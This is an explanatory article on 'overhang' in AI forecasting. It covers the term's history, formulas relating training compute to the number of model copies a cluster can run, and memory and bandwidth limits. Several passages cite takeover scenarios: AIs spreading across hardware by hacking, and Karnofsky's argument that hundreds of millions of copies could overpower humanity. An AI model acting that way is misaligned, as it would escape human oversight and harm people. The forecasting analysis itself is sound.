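# Overhang in neural networks: how computing power, better algorithms and unreleased models can turn into a sudden jump in AI capability

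## What an overhang is

In AI forecasting, an overhang is an unused stock of something that AI progress needs, such as chips, better methods or a finished model, that somebody could quickly put to use. Forecasters care about overhangs because little seems to happen while the stock builds up, but once somebody uses it, AI systems may become far more capable, or far more numerous, in months or even days.

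Developers create one such stock as a by-product of training neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) considered how many copies of the model such a cluster could run after training. One Nvidia H100 GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens of the model's text per second (a token is a unit of text, roughly a short word). If each copy writes 40 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads, one GPU can run 50 copies at once, and the 24,000 GPUs Meta already had could run 1.2 million. Practical limits would make the real number lower.

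This had no dramatic effect in 2024, because a copy of Llama 3 70B could not do most people's jobs. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If the same ratios hold for the first AGI, its developer will go from having no such system to having about a million of them on the day training ends. In devrandom's view, one digital worker poses little risk, but a million working together might amount to a superintelligence. Readers disputed that last step. One pointed out that the world already contains 8 billion human minds, so someone has to explain why another million would change so much. The objection is fair, since the number of copies does not by itself explain this.

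### Training and running

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters, which is 70 billion for Llama 3 70B. Training is the calculation that sets the parameters' values. Developers train a language model mostly by having it predict the next token of existing text. A program compares each prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. D is the number of tokens processed this way, which was about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers usually follow the main training run with post-training, which improves the network further through methods such as practice on tasks with checkable answers.

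After training, the parameters stay fixed, and anyone who has the parameter file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Engineers call this inference. The model takes in text and produces new text one token at a time. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Additional copies need no further training because they use the same parameters.

Training and running a model both use compute, which means calculation done or available. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Each model is trained once, but running it uses more compute with every token. Since training has to process trillions of tokens in weeks or months, it needs chips that together process text far faster than a single copy of the model does, which is why the same chips can run the million copies.

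### How one word got several meanings

The term predates the language models people now apply it to. At a conference on computing and philosophy in October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined a popular argument about when human-level AI will arrive. As *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) states it, cheap processing power will exceed that of the human brain within several decades, the software will follow within two decades of that, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what supporters and critics should each expect to happen *after* the first human-level AI.

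Sandberg (2010) gave the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as the largest affordable machine can run it. Hardly any computing power is left for a second one, so growth afterwards can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years after it has passed the human level, while researchers still lack the ideas to use it. When they find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a very fast one. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". An optimist about software should therefore expect human-level AI early, followed by a fairly gradual rise, while a pessimist should expect it late, followed by a sharp rise. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late arrival followed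 by a smooth rise.

The post suggests that software is the real constraint. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Adding researchers has limited benefit if each idea depends on the results of the previous experiment, so Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

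The hardware branch of the argument assumes that a machine just big enough to produce the first AI is also just big enough to run it. That is false for neural networks: training Llama 3 70B took a machine about a million times bigger than the one needed to run it. So an AI can arrive at the limit of what its developer can train, which is Sandberg's gentle case, and still have a hardware overhang.

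The idea spread quickly among people who wrote about superintelligence, though they didn't always use the word. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, described how digital minds could multiply to fill the existing hardware. Owners would buy computing time for more copies until another copy would earn less than its computing time cost, or the AIs would spread by other means, such as hacking. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed the idea in a 2012 chapter. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, defined "computing overhang" as tremendous amounts of cheap computing power available to run human-level AIs once somebody works out the software. They imagined AIs soon outnumbering humans and perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster.

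In the same year Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* put the overhang to work in a theory of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, sums up the theory in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people, and later the AI itself, apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Unused hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project that can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines has an easy way to improve. Bostrom gave "content" a similar role, since a machine that learned to read well could learn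 much more by reading the whole internet.

The research group AI Impacts then narrowed the term in *Hardware overhang* (2018) to mean a situation in which developers finish the software for a powerful AI when the world already has enough chips for many copies of it. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, each system needs very expensive hardware, and the first powerful AI stays rare for a while. devrandom prefers this definition because it matches the original use, and that seems right judging by Sandberg's post.

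Meanwhile, other people were using the word for the gains available from better algorithms. An entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, defines computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The entry also describes the familiar scenario of AIs copying themselves across many computers, but the surplus it defines is the computation that existing programs waste, which can exist even if every chip in the world is busy.

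A fourth usage came from Andy Jones, shortly after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, defined an overhang as a state in which people have long been able to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world on a very large scale) but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. Jones's evidence was mostly financial. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could have put $1 billion into a model a hundred times larger, and Jones thought that spending at the time plausibly supported a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times, with timelines measured in months. This definition shifted the term's meaning considerably, from the hardware available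 to run a finished AI to the effort that nobody had yet made to build one.

### The same situation, opposite answers

*Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) proposed giving up the term because researchers were using several different definitions. Stein-Perlman's friends also disagreed about its meaning, and their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered that definition useless. Very little hardware would be enough to train a human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is uninformative unless the speaker specifies which methods are available. If people had to choose one definition, Stein-Perlman favored saying that a compute overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up, but thought it better to avoid the term or define it at every use.

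Suppose a developer can get at most 100,000 chips this year. It trains a model on all of them, and each chip can then run 10 copies of the model. There is a large overhang by AI Impacts' definition, because a million copies can start work at once, but none by Stein-Perlman's, because the next training run cannot be any bigger.

In a different example, the developer trains on 1,000 chips although it could have had 100,000, and the finished model uses so much computation per answer that one copy occupies 500 chips. The next training run could use 100 times as many chips, so Stein-Perlman's overhang is large. But the training cluster can run only two copies of the model, and all 100,000 chips could run only 200.

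The choice between these definitions affects which policies make sense. A developer that spends all it can on training uses up the overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense. In AI Impacts' sense, the same spending will usually add to the overhang, since the bigger cluster can run copies of the model when training ends. Moving fast to reduce the overhang can therefore be sensible under the first definition and counterproductive under the second, and people who argue about it without saying which they mean will misunderstand each other.

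Readers of Stein-Perlman's post mostly agreed that writers should define the term, though some wanted to keep it. One reader listed seven things they used "overhang" to mean, including how much more compute it takes to build an advanced AI than to run it, the chance that a few hackers in a garage make a breakthrough, and how likely controls on compute are to change the course of AI research. These meanings differ in kind, since the first is a ratio that one can calculate and the second is a guess about who will make a discovery.

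Another reader objected that the proposed definition had little to do with Bostrom's question, which was what happens after the first AGI, and suggested splitting the term at that point:

- A *pre-AGI* overhang exists to the degree that somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs have grown to the largest attainable size. Perhaps current methods would already do, given more scale. Or perhaps they would not, and important ideas are waiting within reach.
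- A *post-AGI* overhang is the gap between how intelligent the first AGI is and how intelligent a better design would be with the same training compute, once AI-assisted research has had a few rounds to find that design.

The split is useful because an overhang that brings AGI sooner poses a different problem from one that speeds up events afterwards. But it leaves the term "post-AGI overhang" ambiguous. The million idle copies also belong to the time after AGI, yet this reader's use of the term excludes them, because it covers methods and not the number of chips. Sorting overhangs by date still mixes chips with ideas, so it works better to sort them by what has accumulated.

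### Stock, barrier, release, limit

Whatever the definition, an overhang has four parts: a *stock* that builds up, a *barrier* that keeps people from using it, a *release* that removes the barrier, and a *limit* on how fast anyone can use the stock after that. A claim about an overhang that leaves out one of these parts is usually weak on that part.

When people describe an overhang, the part they most often leave out is the barrier that kept the resource from being used earlier. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asked why an AI able to read at enormous speed would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helpful, a project would normally be using a lot of it long before its AI approached human ability. Another reader suggested that less capable systems might be unable to use these resources at all, with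 the ability arriving in one jump, but admitted that this jump would then need an explanation other than the overhang.

The history of language models mostly supports the objection where content is concerned. The models learned to read by processing a large part of the internet, so no untouched body of text was left for the first model that could read well. The objection doesn't hold for the chips that will run copies of the model. These chips are in the training cluster and are fully occupied until training ends, and the finished model doesn't exist before then, so the stock can build up without anyone being foolish or slow.

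Jones's case shows the other parts. The stock was money and chips. The barrier was executives' belief that language models were interesting research with no near-term profit. One reader added in a reply that OpenAI's larger rivals could have copied its approach cheaply but did not believe that simple methods would keep improving with scale. GPT-3 was to be the release, as a public demonstration. Whether a release is sudden or takes a few years depends on practical limits, and Jones described two. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at the same time could have bought the whole supply, and factories would have struggled to produce more within months. Making 500,000 chips work together was also a much harder engineering problem than connecting 500.

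An overhang is also finite, so people can use it up only once. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* objected to Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff because hardware and content overhangs are one-off events. Using one up makes AI more capable, but it has a lasting effect on the speed of progress only if the gain goes back into research, for example because the new copies of the AI work on AI.

Four stocks matter for neural networks. Two consist of chips, one of ideas and one of finished models.

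| Stock | Term | Barrier | Release | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for running copies | Hardware overhang | The model does not exist until training ends | Training ends | Memory, electricity, rival uses for the chips |
| Chips for training | Training-compute overhang | Cost, doubt, or a rule against larger runs | Somebody decides to spend, or the rule lapses | Time to connect the chips and complete a run |
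| Unused methods | Algorithmic overhang | Nobody has found, tested or adopted them | A discovery, or its publication | Experiments, and often a new training run |
| Unreleased models | Release gap | The developer holds the model back | Public release, or theft | Chips to serve users, and users' time to adapt |

The release gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public model. It is separate from "capability overhang", which often means abilities that a public model already has but its users don't use.

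The effects of the stocks can also multiply. If a developer had found a way to run Llama 3 70B with a tenth of the computation, and no other limit had applied, the cluster of 24,000 GPUs could have run 12 million copies instead of 1.2 million.

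## Why training costs more than running, and how many copies that allows

How many copies of a new model its training cluster can run depends mostly on how many tokens the model processed in training, how long the training took, and how fast each copy generates tokens. The model's size does not affect this number, because a larger network increases the computing power needed for training and for running by the same factor.

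### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

To process a token, a network with N parameters multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per parameter add up to about 2N FLOP per token, or 140 billion for Llama 3 70B, whether the network is reading a user's prompt or producing output.

In training, the network first does this same calculation, the forward pass, to predict the next token. The training program then works back through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, explains why this backward pass takes about twice as much computation. At every layer, the program has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations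 is about as big as the forward pass through that layer. Training therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, and 6ND for the whole run.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, both used this rule. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, still uses the factor of 6 but adds a term for the length of the text.

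The added term covers attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the earlier ones. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. The GPT-3 paper left out attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute of the models in question. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, though, attention takes as much compute as everything else once the number of tokens in the text reaches 12 times the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a width of 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. A model working through a large program or a stack of documents can reach this length, and each token then takes about twice as much compute as the 2N rule predicts.

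In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to count only the *active* parameters, those that process a given token. Such a network divides many of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. Using all the parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

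### From compute to copies

Training takes about 6ND operations and producing one token takes about 2N, so a training run uses as much compute as producing 3D tokens, three times the number the model was trained on. For Llama 3 70B, that is 45 trillion tokens, which one copy writing 40 tokens per second would need about 36,000 years to produce. If a cluster trained the model in 90 days, it can produce that many tokens in another 90 days by running about 145,000 copies at once.

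In general, if training takes T seconds and each copy writes v tokens per second:

number of copies = 3D / (T × v)

In the example, that is 45 trillion divided by 7.8 million seconds and then by 40. The formula assumes equal utilisation, so that chips reach the same share of their top speed in training and in generating text. They usually reach a lower share when generating text, mainly because of memory, and this reduces the number of copies in proportion.

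devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million copies of the same model used the number of chips in Meta's cluster and the speed of each chip, but not the length of the training run. A chip that can generate 2,000 tokens per second can train on about a third as many, so 24,000 of them would process all 15 trillion training tokens in 11 days. Setting T to 11 days in the formula gives 1.2 million copies again. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only about 2,900 of these chips, and 2,900 chips can run 145,000 copies.

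Both calculations are correct, but they describe different clusters. The longer run seems a better guide to the first AGI, because a developer will probably spend months training its most capable model on its largest cluster. Three months after Llama 3 70B, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took six times as much compute to train. At the same speed per chip, 24,000 H100s would need about 65 days to train it and could then run about 207,000 copies. The 1.2 million figure is higher because it pairs a very large cluster with a model that was small for it.

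The calculation can be repeated for other models using Epoch AI's data on tokens and active parameters. The numbers of copies in this table are based on a 90-day run, 40 tokens per second and equal utilisation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 13,500 |
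| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 145,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 150,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 143,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | none | 149,000 |

The last four models differ more than tenfold in active parameters, but the number of copies is nearly the same because their developers trained them on about the same amount of text. At the speed per chip in devrandom's example, however, a 90-day training run would need a cluster of about 1,400 H100s for Kimi K2 and more than 17,000 for Llama 3.1 405B.

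### How fast should one copy write?

The choice of v is partly arbitrary. Forty tokens per second is a comfortable speed for a chatbot, but a person at work produces far fewer words, even counting silent thought. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares published estimates, gives average typing speed as 1.16 tokens per second and average reading speed as 5.28. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens per minute, or 1.66 per second. At that speed, the cluster that trained Llama 3 70B in 90 days could run 3.5 million copies, compared with 145,000 at 40 tokens per second.

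The cluster produces about 5.8 million tokens per second in total, whether from a few fast copies or many slow ones. An estimate in "human equivalents" also assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. The estimate will be too high if the model needs long chains of reasoning to do what a person does quickly.

The same post also explains an estimate by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips it had used to train it. Davidson assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. OpenAI had not published the number of parameters, so he inferred 500 billion from the compute, using the Chinchilla rule explained below. A model of that size needs 10¹² FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough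 for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

Someone who knows the training compute but not the number of training tokens, D, needs the number of active parameters, N, to estimate the number of copies. *Counting AGIs* gives a second estimate for GPT-4 this way, using 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 100-day run and a rumoured 1.76 trillion parameters. At 13.3 tokens per second per copy, the result is about 52,000 copies if every parameter is active and 518,000 if only a tenth are. This is consistent with N cancelling when D is known, because with the compute fixed, a tenth as many active parameters implies ten times as many training tokens, about 20 trillion instead of 2 trillion.

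### What happens as training runs grow

A developer with 100 times more compute can use it to train a bigger network, train on more data, or both. If it trains a network 100 times bigger on the same data, it can run only as many copies as before, because its cluster and the compute each copy needs both grow by a factor of 100. If it keeps the network the same size and uses 100 times more data, it can run 100 times more copies.

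The 2022 work on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, suggested increasing parameters and training tokens in step as training compute grows. For a given amount of compute, the researchers got the best predictions with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into 6ND gives 120N², so parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of training compute. If T and v are fixed, so does the number of copies. A hundredfold increase in compute allows a network 10 times bigger to be trained on 10 times more data, and the new cluster can run 10 times more copies.

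A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* described the same effect on a smaller scale: a model 3 times bigger takes 9 times as much compute to train but only 3 times as much to run. Davidson's extrapolation also relies on this effect. If GPT-5 had 10 times the parameters and data of GPT-4, and GPT-6 had 10 times those of GPT-5, OpenAI could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. OpenAI didn't scale up its models this way. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

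Developers also now train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule gives the best model for a fixed *training* budget but doesn't account for the cost of running it. A company with millions of users has a reason to train a smaller network for longer, because each answer will then be cheaper. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Chinchilla, but Meta trained it on 214 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2 was trained on 484 per active parameter. For a fixed amount of training compute, halving the network and doubling the data doubles the number of copies but somewhat reduces quality. Commercial pressure for cheap answers therefore enlarges the hardware overhang as a side effect.

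Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes even faster growth in copies. He accepted that under the Chinchilla rule, the compute needed to run a model rises as the square root of the compute used to train it. But he expected better algorithms to cancel this rise, so that a much stronger model would need about as much compute per token as GPT-4. The number of copies would then grow in direct proportion to training compute, so 10,000 times more training compute would allow 10,000 times more copies, rather than the 100 times more that the Chinchilla rule alone gives. He used this assumption to reach his estimate of perhaps 100 million human equivalents for the first AGI. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from whether they assume that running compute stays flat or follows the Chinchilla rule.

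Longer training runs reduce the number of copies. For a fixed amount of training compute, a run that lasts twice as long needs half the chips, which can then run half the copies. *Counting AGIs* gives training times of 35 days for GPT-3 and 95 for GPT-4, and Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Run length has an economic limit, because a very long run locks the developer into chips and methods that others will have surpassed by the time it ends. Epoch AI estimated this limit at about nine months and expected the largest runs to reach it around 2027. If the training of Llama 3 70B were spread over nine months, the cluster used could run only 48,000 copies.

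Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule. The number of copies the training chips could run would multiply by about 2.2 each year if training runs stayed the same length, but by only 1.6 if runs kept lengthening at the recent rate. Once runs can't get any longer, developers who want to keep compute growing at the same rate will have to add chips faster, and those chips will be available to run copies when training ends.

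### When training consists of running the model

Reinforcement learning includes running the model as part of training it. In this kind of post-training, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes 2N operations, the same as when a user runs the model, and learning from it takes another 6N. If the developer learns once from everything the model generates, each token takes 8N operations, and a quarter of the compute goes into running the model. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten and learns from the rest, the average falls to 2.6N per token, and running the model takes more than three quarters of the compute.

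In 2025 Transformer reported that the cost of effective post-training was approaching that of the main training run. If the two were equal, post-training would account for half of all training compute. The rise was recent, and the Epoch AI researchers quoted in the article did not think post-training could keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year.

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens of text and then spends the same amount of compute on reinforcement learning, the whole run takes 12ND operations and the formula for the number of copies becomes 6D / (T × v). If the run must still finish in 90 days, the cluster has to be twice as big and can run 290,000 copies. If the run takes 180 days instead, the cluster stays the same size and can still run 145,000 copies.

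The change also lets the copies start work more suddenly. A developer that trains this way is already running tens of thousands of copies of the unfinished model, on chips and software set up for the purpose. When training ends, it can give the copies different work without first converting a system built only for training.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky gave a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He argued that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that went into it to "run several hundred million copies for about a year each". The number of copies would equal roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

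Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The number of copies that could run at once depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster that finished training in a year could run about 300 million copies simultaneously. One that finished in 90 days would have to be four times as big and could run about 1.3 billion.

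Both inputs come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, partly by comparison with biology, and then asked when somebody could afford it, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Karnofsky adapted these estimates to a scenario in which such an AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. The figure of 10¹⁴ for running the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The figure of 10³⁰ for training it is about ten times the compute that would be available in 2036 under Cotra's central estimate, and is at about the 30th percentile of the training requirement estimated by one of the report's methods.

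With Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run a copy, and the same training compute, the result would be 30 million copies for a year. Karnofsky nevertheless considered several hundred million a low figure, because the central estimate of training compute is also far higher. Davidson gives Cotra's median as 10³⁵ FLOP, which would be enough to run three trillion copies for a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Because the estimate can range from 30 million to 3 trillion within a single report's assumptions, it isn't a forecast of how many copies would exist.

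The result depends on the huge gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. A language model that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to produce 40 tokens per second has about 1.25 trillion active parameters. To use 10³⁰ FLOP on training a network of that size, a developer would need about 130,000 trillion tokens, nearly 9,000 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on and more than 100,000 per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer would instead use the same compute to train a network of about 91 trillion parameters, and that much compute would run only about 4.3 million copies for a year.

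So Karnofsky's number depends on the first human-level AI being a fairly small model trained on an extraordinary amount of data. No existing body of text is large enough for that. Reinforcement learning makes the assumption less implausible, since the model generates its own training data, but 100,000 tokens per parameter is still far beyond anything in Epoch AI's data. A few million copies seems easier to defend for a training run of that size, unless better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power needed to run each copy.

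### Estimates for recent large models

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training data or parameter count, so the formula can't be applied to it directly. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* started from the chips OpenAI uses to serve its customers. It put these at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, about 44% of the company's total, with enough usable capacity for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It estimated that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token under the 2N rule. The chips could therefore produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from usage figures was about 20 trillion, and combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

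At 40 tokens per second, 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 5.5 million copies of GPT-5 running continuously. Epoch AI instead compared GPT-5's output with the speed of human thought and with the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to finish software tasks. It estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only work that GPT-5 can already do.

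These millions are larger than the figures in the table mainly because Epoch AI counted the chips that serve a whole customer base. The training cluster is only part of what a big developer owns. A company that finishes an AGI could also run it on its other chips, if it were willing to interrupt its existing services.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could by themselves run "millions of instances" of it, given the clusters expected by about 2027. Each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. One can check this against a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a main training run of that size before 2027. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would have 2.9 trillion active parameters and 58 trillion training tokens. If training took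 90 days, the same cluster could then run about 560,000 copies at 40 tokens per second each. It could run 1.3 million copies at 10 times the internal-monologue speed that Aschenbrenner uses, but only about 130,000 at 100 times that speed. Amodei's figure is therefore plausible at the slow end of his speed range. The fast end would require a smaller model trained on more data, or many chips from outside the training cluster.

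## What limits the number of copies in practice

The estimates so far assume equal utilisation, count each copy as one worker, and treat every chip in the cluster as available to run copies. Memory limits, long reasoning and competing uses of the chips all reduce these estimates, by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the job.

### Each copy needs its own memory

When a language model processes a token, it calculates two lists of numbers at each layer, called a key and a value. Attention compares every later token with the keys and takes information from the matching values, so the software stores both lists in a *key-value cache* for reuse. The cache is a copy's working memory of its conversation, documents and reasoning.

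Copies on one server share a single set of parameters, but each needs its own cache because a cache depends on the text the copy has processed. A copy reading a contract cannot use the cache of a copy repairing a program. The main exception is when several copies begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The software can then store the cache for that text once for all of them.

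For Llama 3 70B, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates a cache of 327,680 bytes per token. The network has 80 layers with 8 keys and 8 values each, every key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. At the same precision, the parameters occupy 140 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of fast memory, which leaves 500 GB for caches. devrandom's estimate of 50 copies per GPU puts 400 copies on this server, so each has room for about 3,800 tokens, or half a dozen pages. Copies that need to remember more text leave room for fewer others:

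| Text each copy holds | Cache per copy | Copies on 8 H100s | Copies on 24,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 tokens | 1.25 GB | 400 | 1.2 million |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 190 | 570,000 |
| 32,000 tokens | 10.5 GB | 47 | 141,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 41.9 GB | 11 | 33,000 |

A chatbot answering short questions stays near the top of the table. A copy that has spent hours working on a large program can reach the bottom row, where memory limits reduce the simple estimate by a factor of 36. The smaller cluster that trains the model in 90 days could then run about 4,000 copies instead of 145,000. Storing parameters and caches at half the precision would raise the number of copies per server from 11 to 27.

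Running copies more slowly doesn't remove the memory limit. The 90-day cluster has enough arithmetic to run 3.5 million copies at the speed of a person's internal monologue, but only enough memory for each to hold about 160 tokens, or a short paragraph. Software can move a waiting copy's cache to cheaper memory and fetch it back later. Singh puts the usual connection to that memory at about a fiftieth of the speed of the H100's own memory, so moving the cache suits copies that pause for minutes but not those that write continuously.

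### Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic

To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory. Each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte fetched. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so running a single copy leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

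Training avoids this waste because the text already exists, so the network can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it fetches for all of them. A copy writing new text has to finish one token before it can start the next. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the same contrast within a single request, where reading the prompt resembles training and is often limited by arithmetic, while writing the answer is limited by memory. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the language model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing as when reading.

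Operators recover much of the loss by running many copies together, so that each parameter they fetch serves one token from every copy. But the chip still has to fetch each copy's cache separately. When every copy of Llama 3 70B holds 128,000 tokens, Singh's equations give a maximum of 11.3 operations per byte, however many copies run together. That would keep an H100 below 4% of its top arithmetic speed. Singh derived these limits from hardware specifications and did not measure them. The hardware trend has made the problem worse. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

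Mixture-of-experts models have a further difficulty, because different copies need different parameters at the same moment. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large group of copies of DeepSeek-V3 may need nearly all of its 671 billion parameters, although each token uses only 37 billion. An operator must therefore run many more copies together before each becomes cheap.

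A reader of devrandom's post used memory to argue against the million copies. The reader assumed that AGI needs 100 trillion parameters, which they considered roughly brain-sized, and that each copy's cache is only 1% as large as the parameters. At one byte per parameter, each cache would take up 1 TB, about the memory of a dozen H100s, so a million copies would need more than ten million chips.

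The calculation is right, but the cluster that trained such a network would also be enormous. Training it on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 4.1 million H100s at the speed per chip in devrandom's example. Their memory could hold about 330,000 of these caches, but the chips could compute fast enough to run only 145,000 copies at 40 tokens per second. Under the Chinchilla rule, the network would need 133 times more data and a cluster 133 times bigger. The objection shows that a million copies of a brain-sized model would be very expensive, but not that the training cluster could run only a few.

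Another reader replied that prices suggested writing was only 3 to 10 times less efficient than reading. OpenAI was charging three times as much for tokens its models wrote as for tokens they read, and Anthropic five times as much. A later measurement fits this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each eight-GPU server read 52,300 tokens per second and wrote 22,300, with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. But the original objector answered that prices average over many requests, including short ones that need little cache, so they don't measure the cost of running a copy that has to keep a whole project in memory.

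### A check against a real service

DeepSeek's published figures for its own service provide a rough test of the formula for the number of copies. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company's models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours in February 2025, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each stream of text, using an average of about 1,800 GPUs. This implies about 93,000 copies generating text at once, or 51 per GPU. Each cache held an average of 4,989 tokens.

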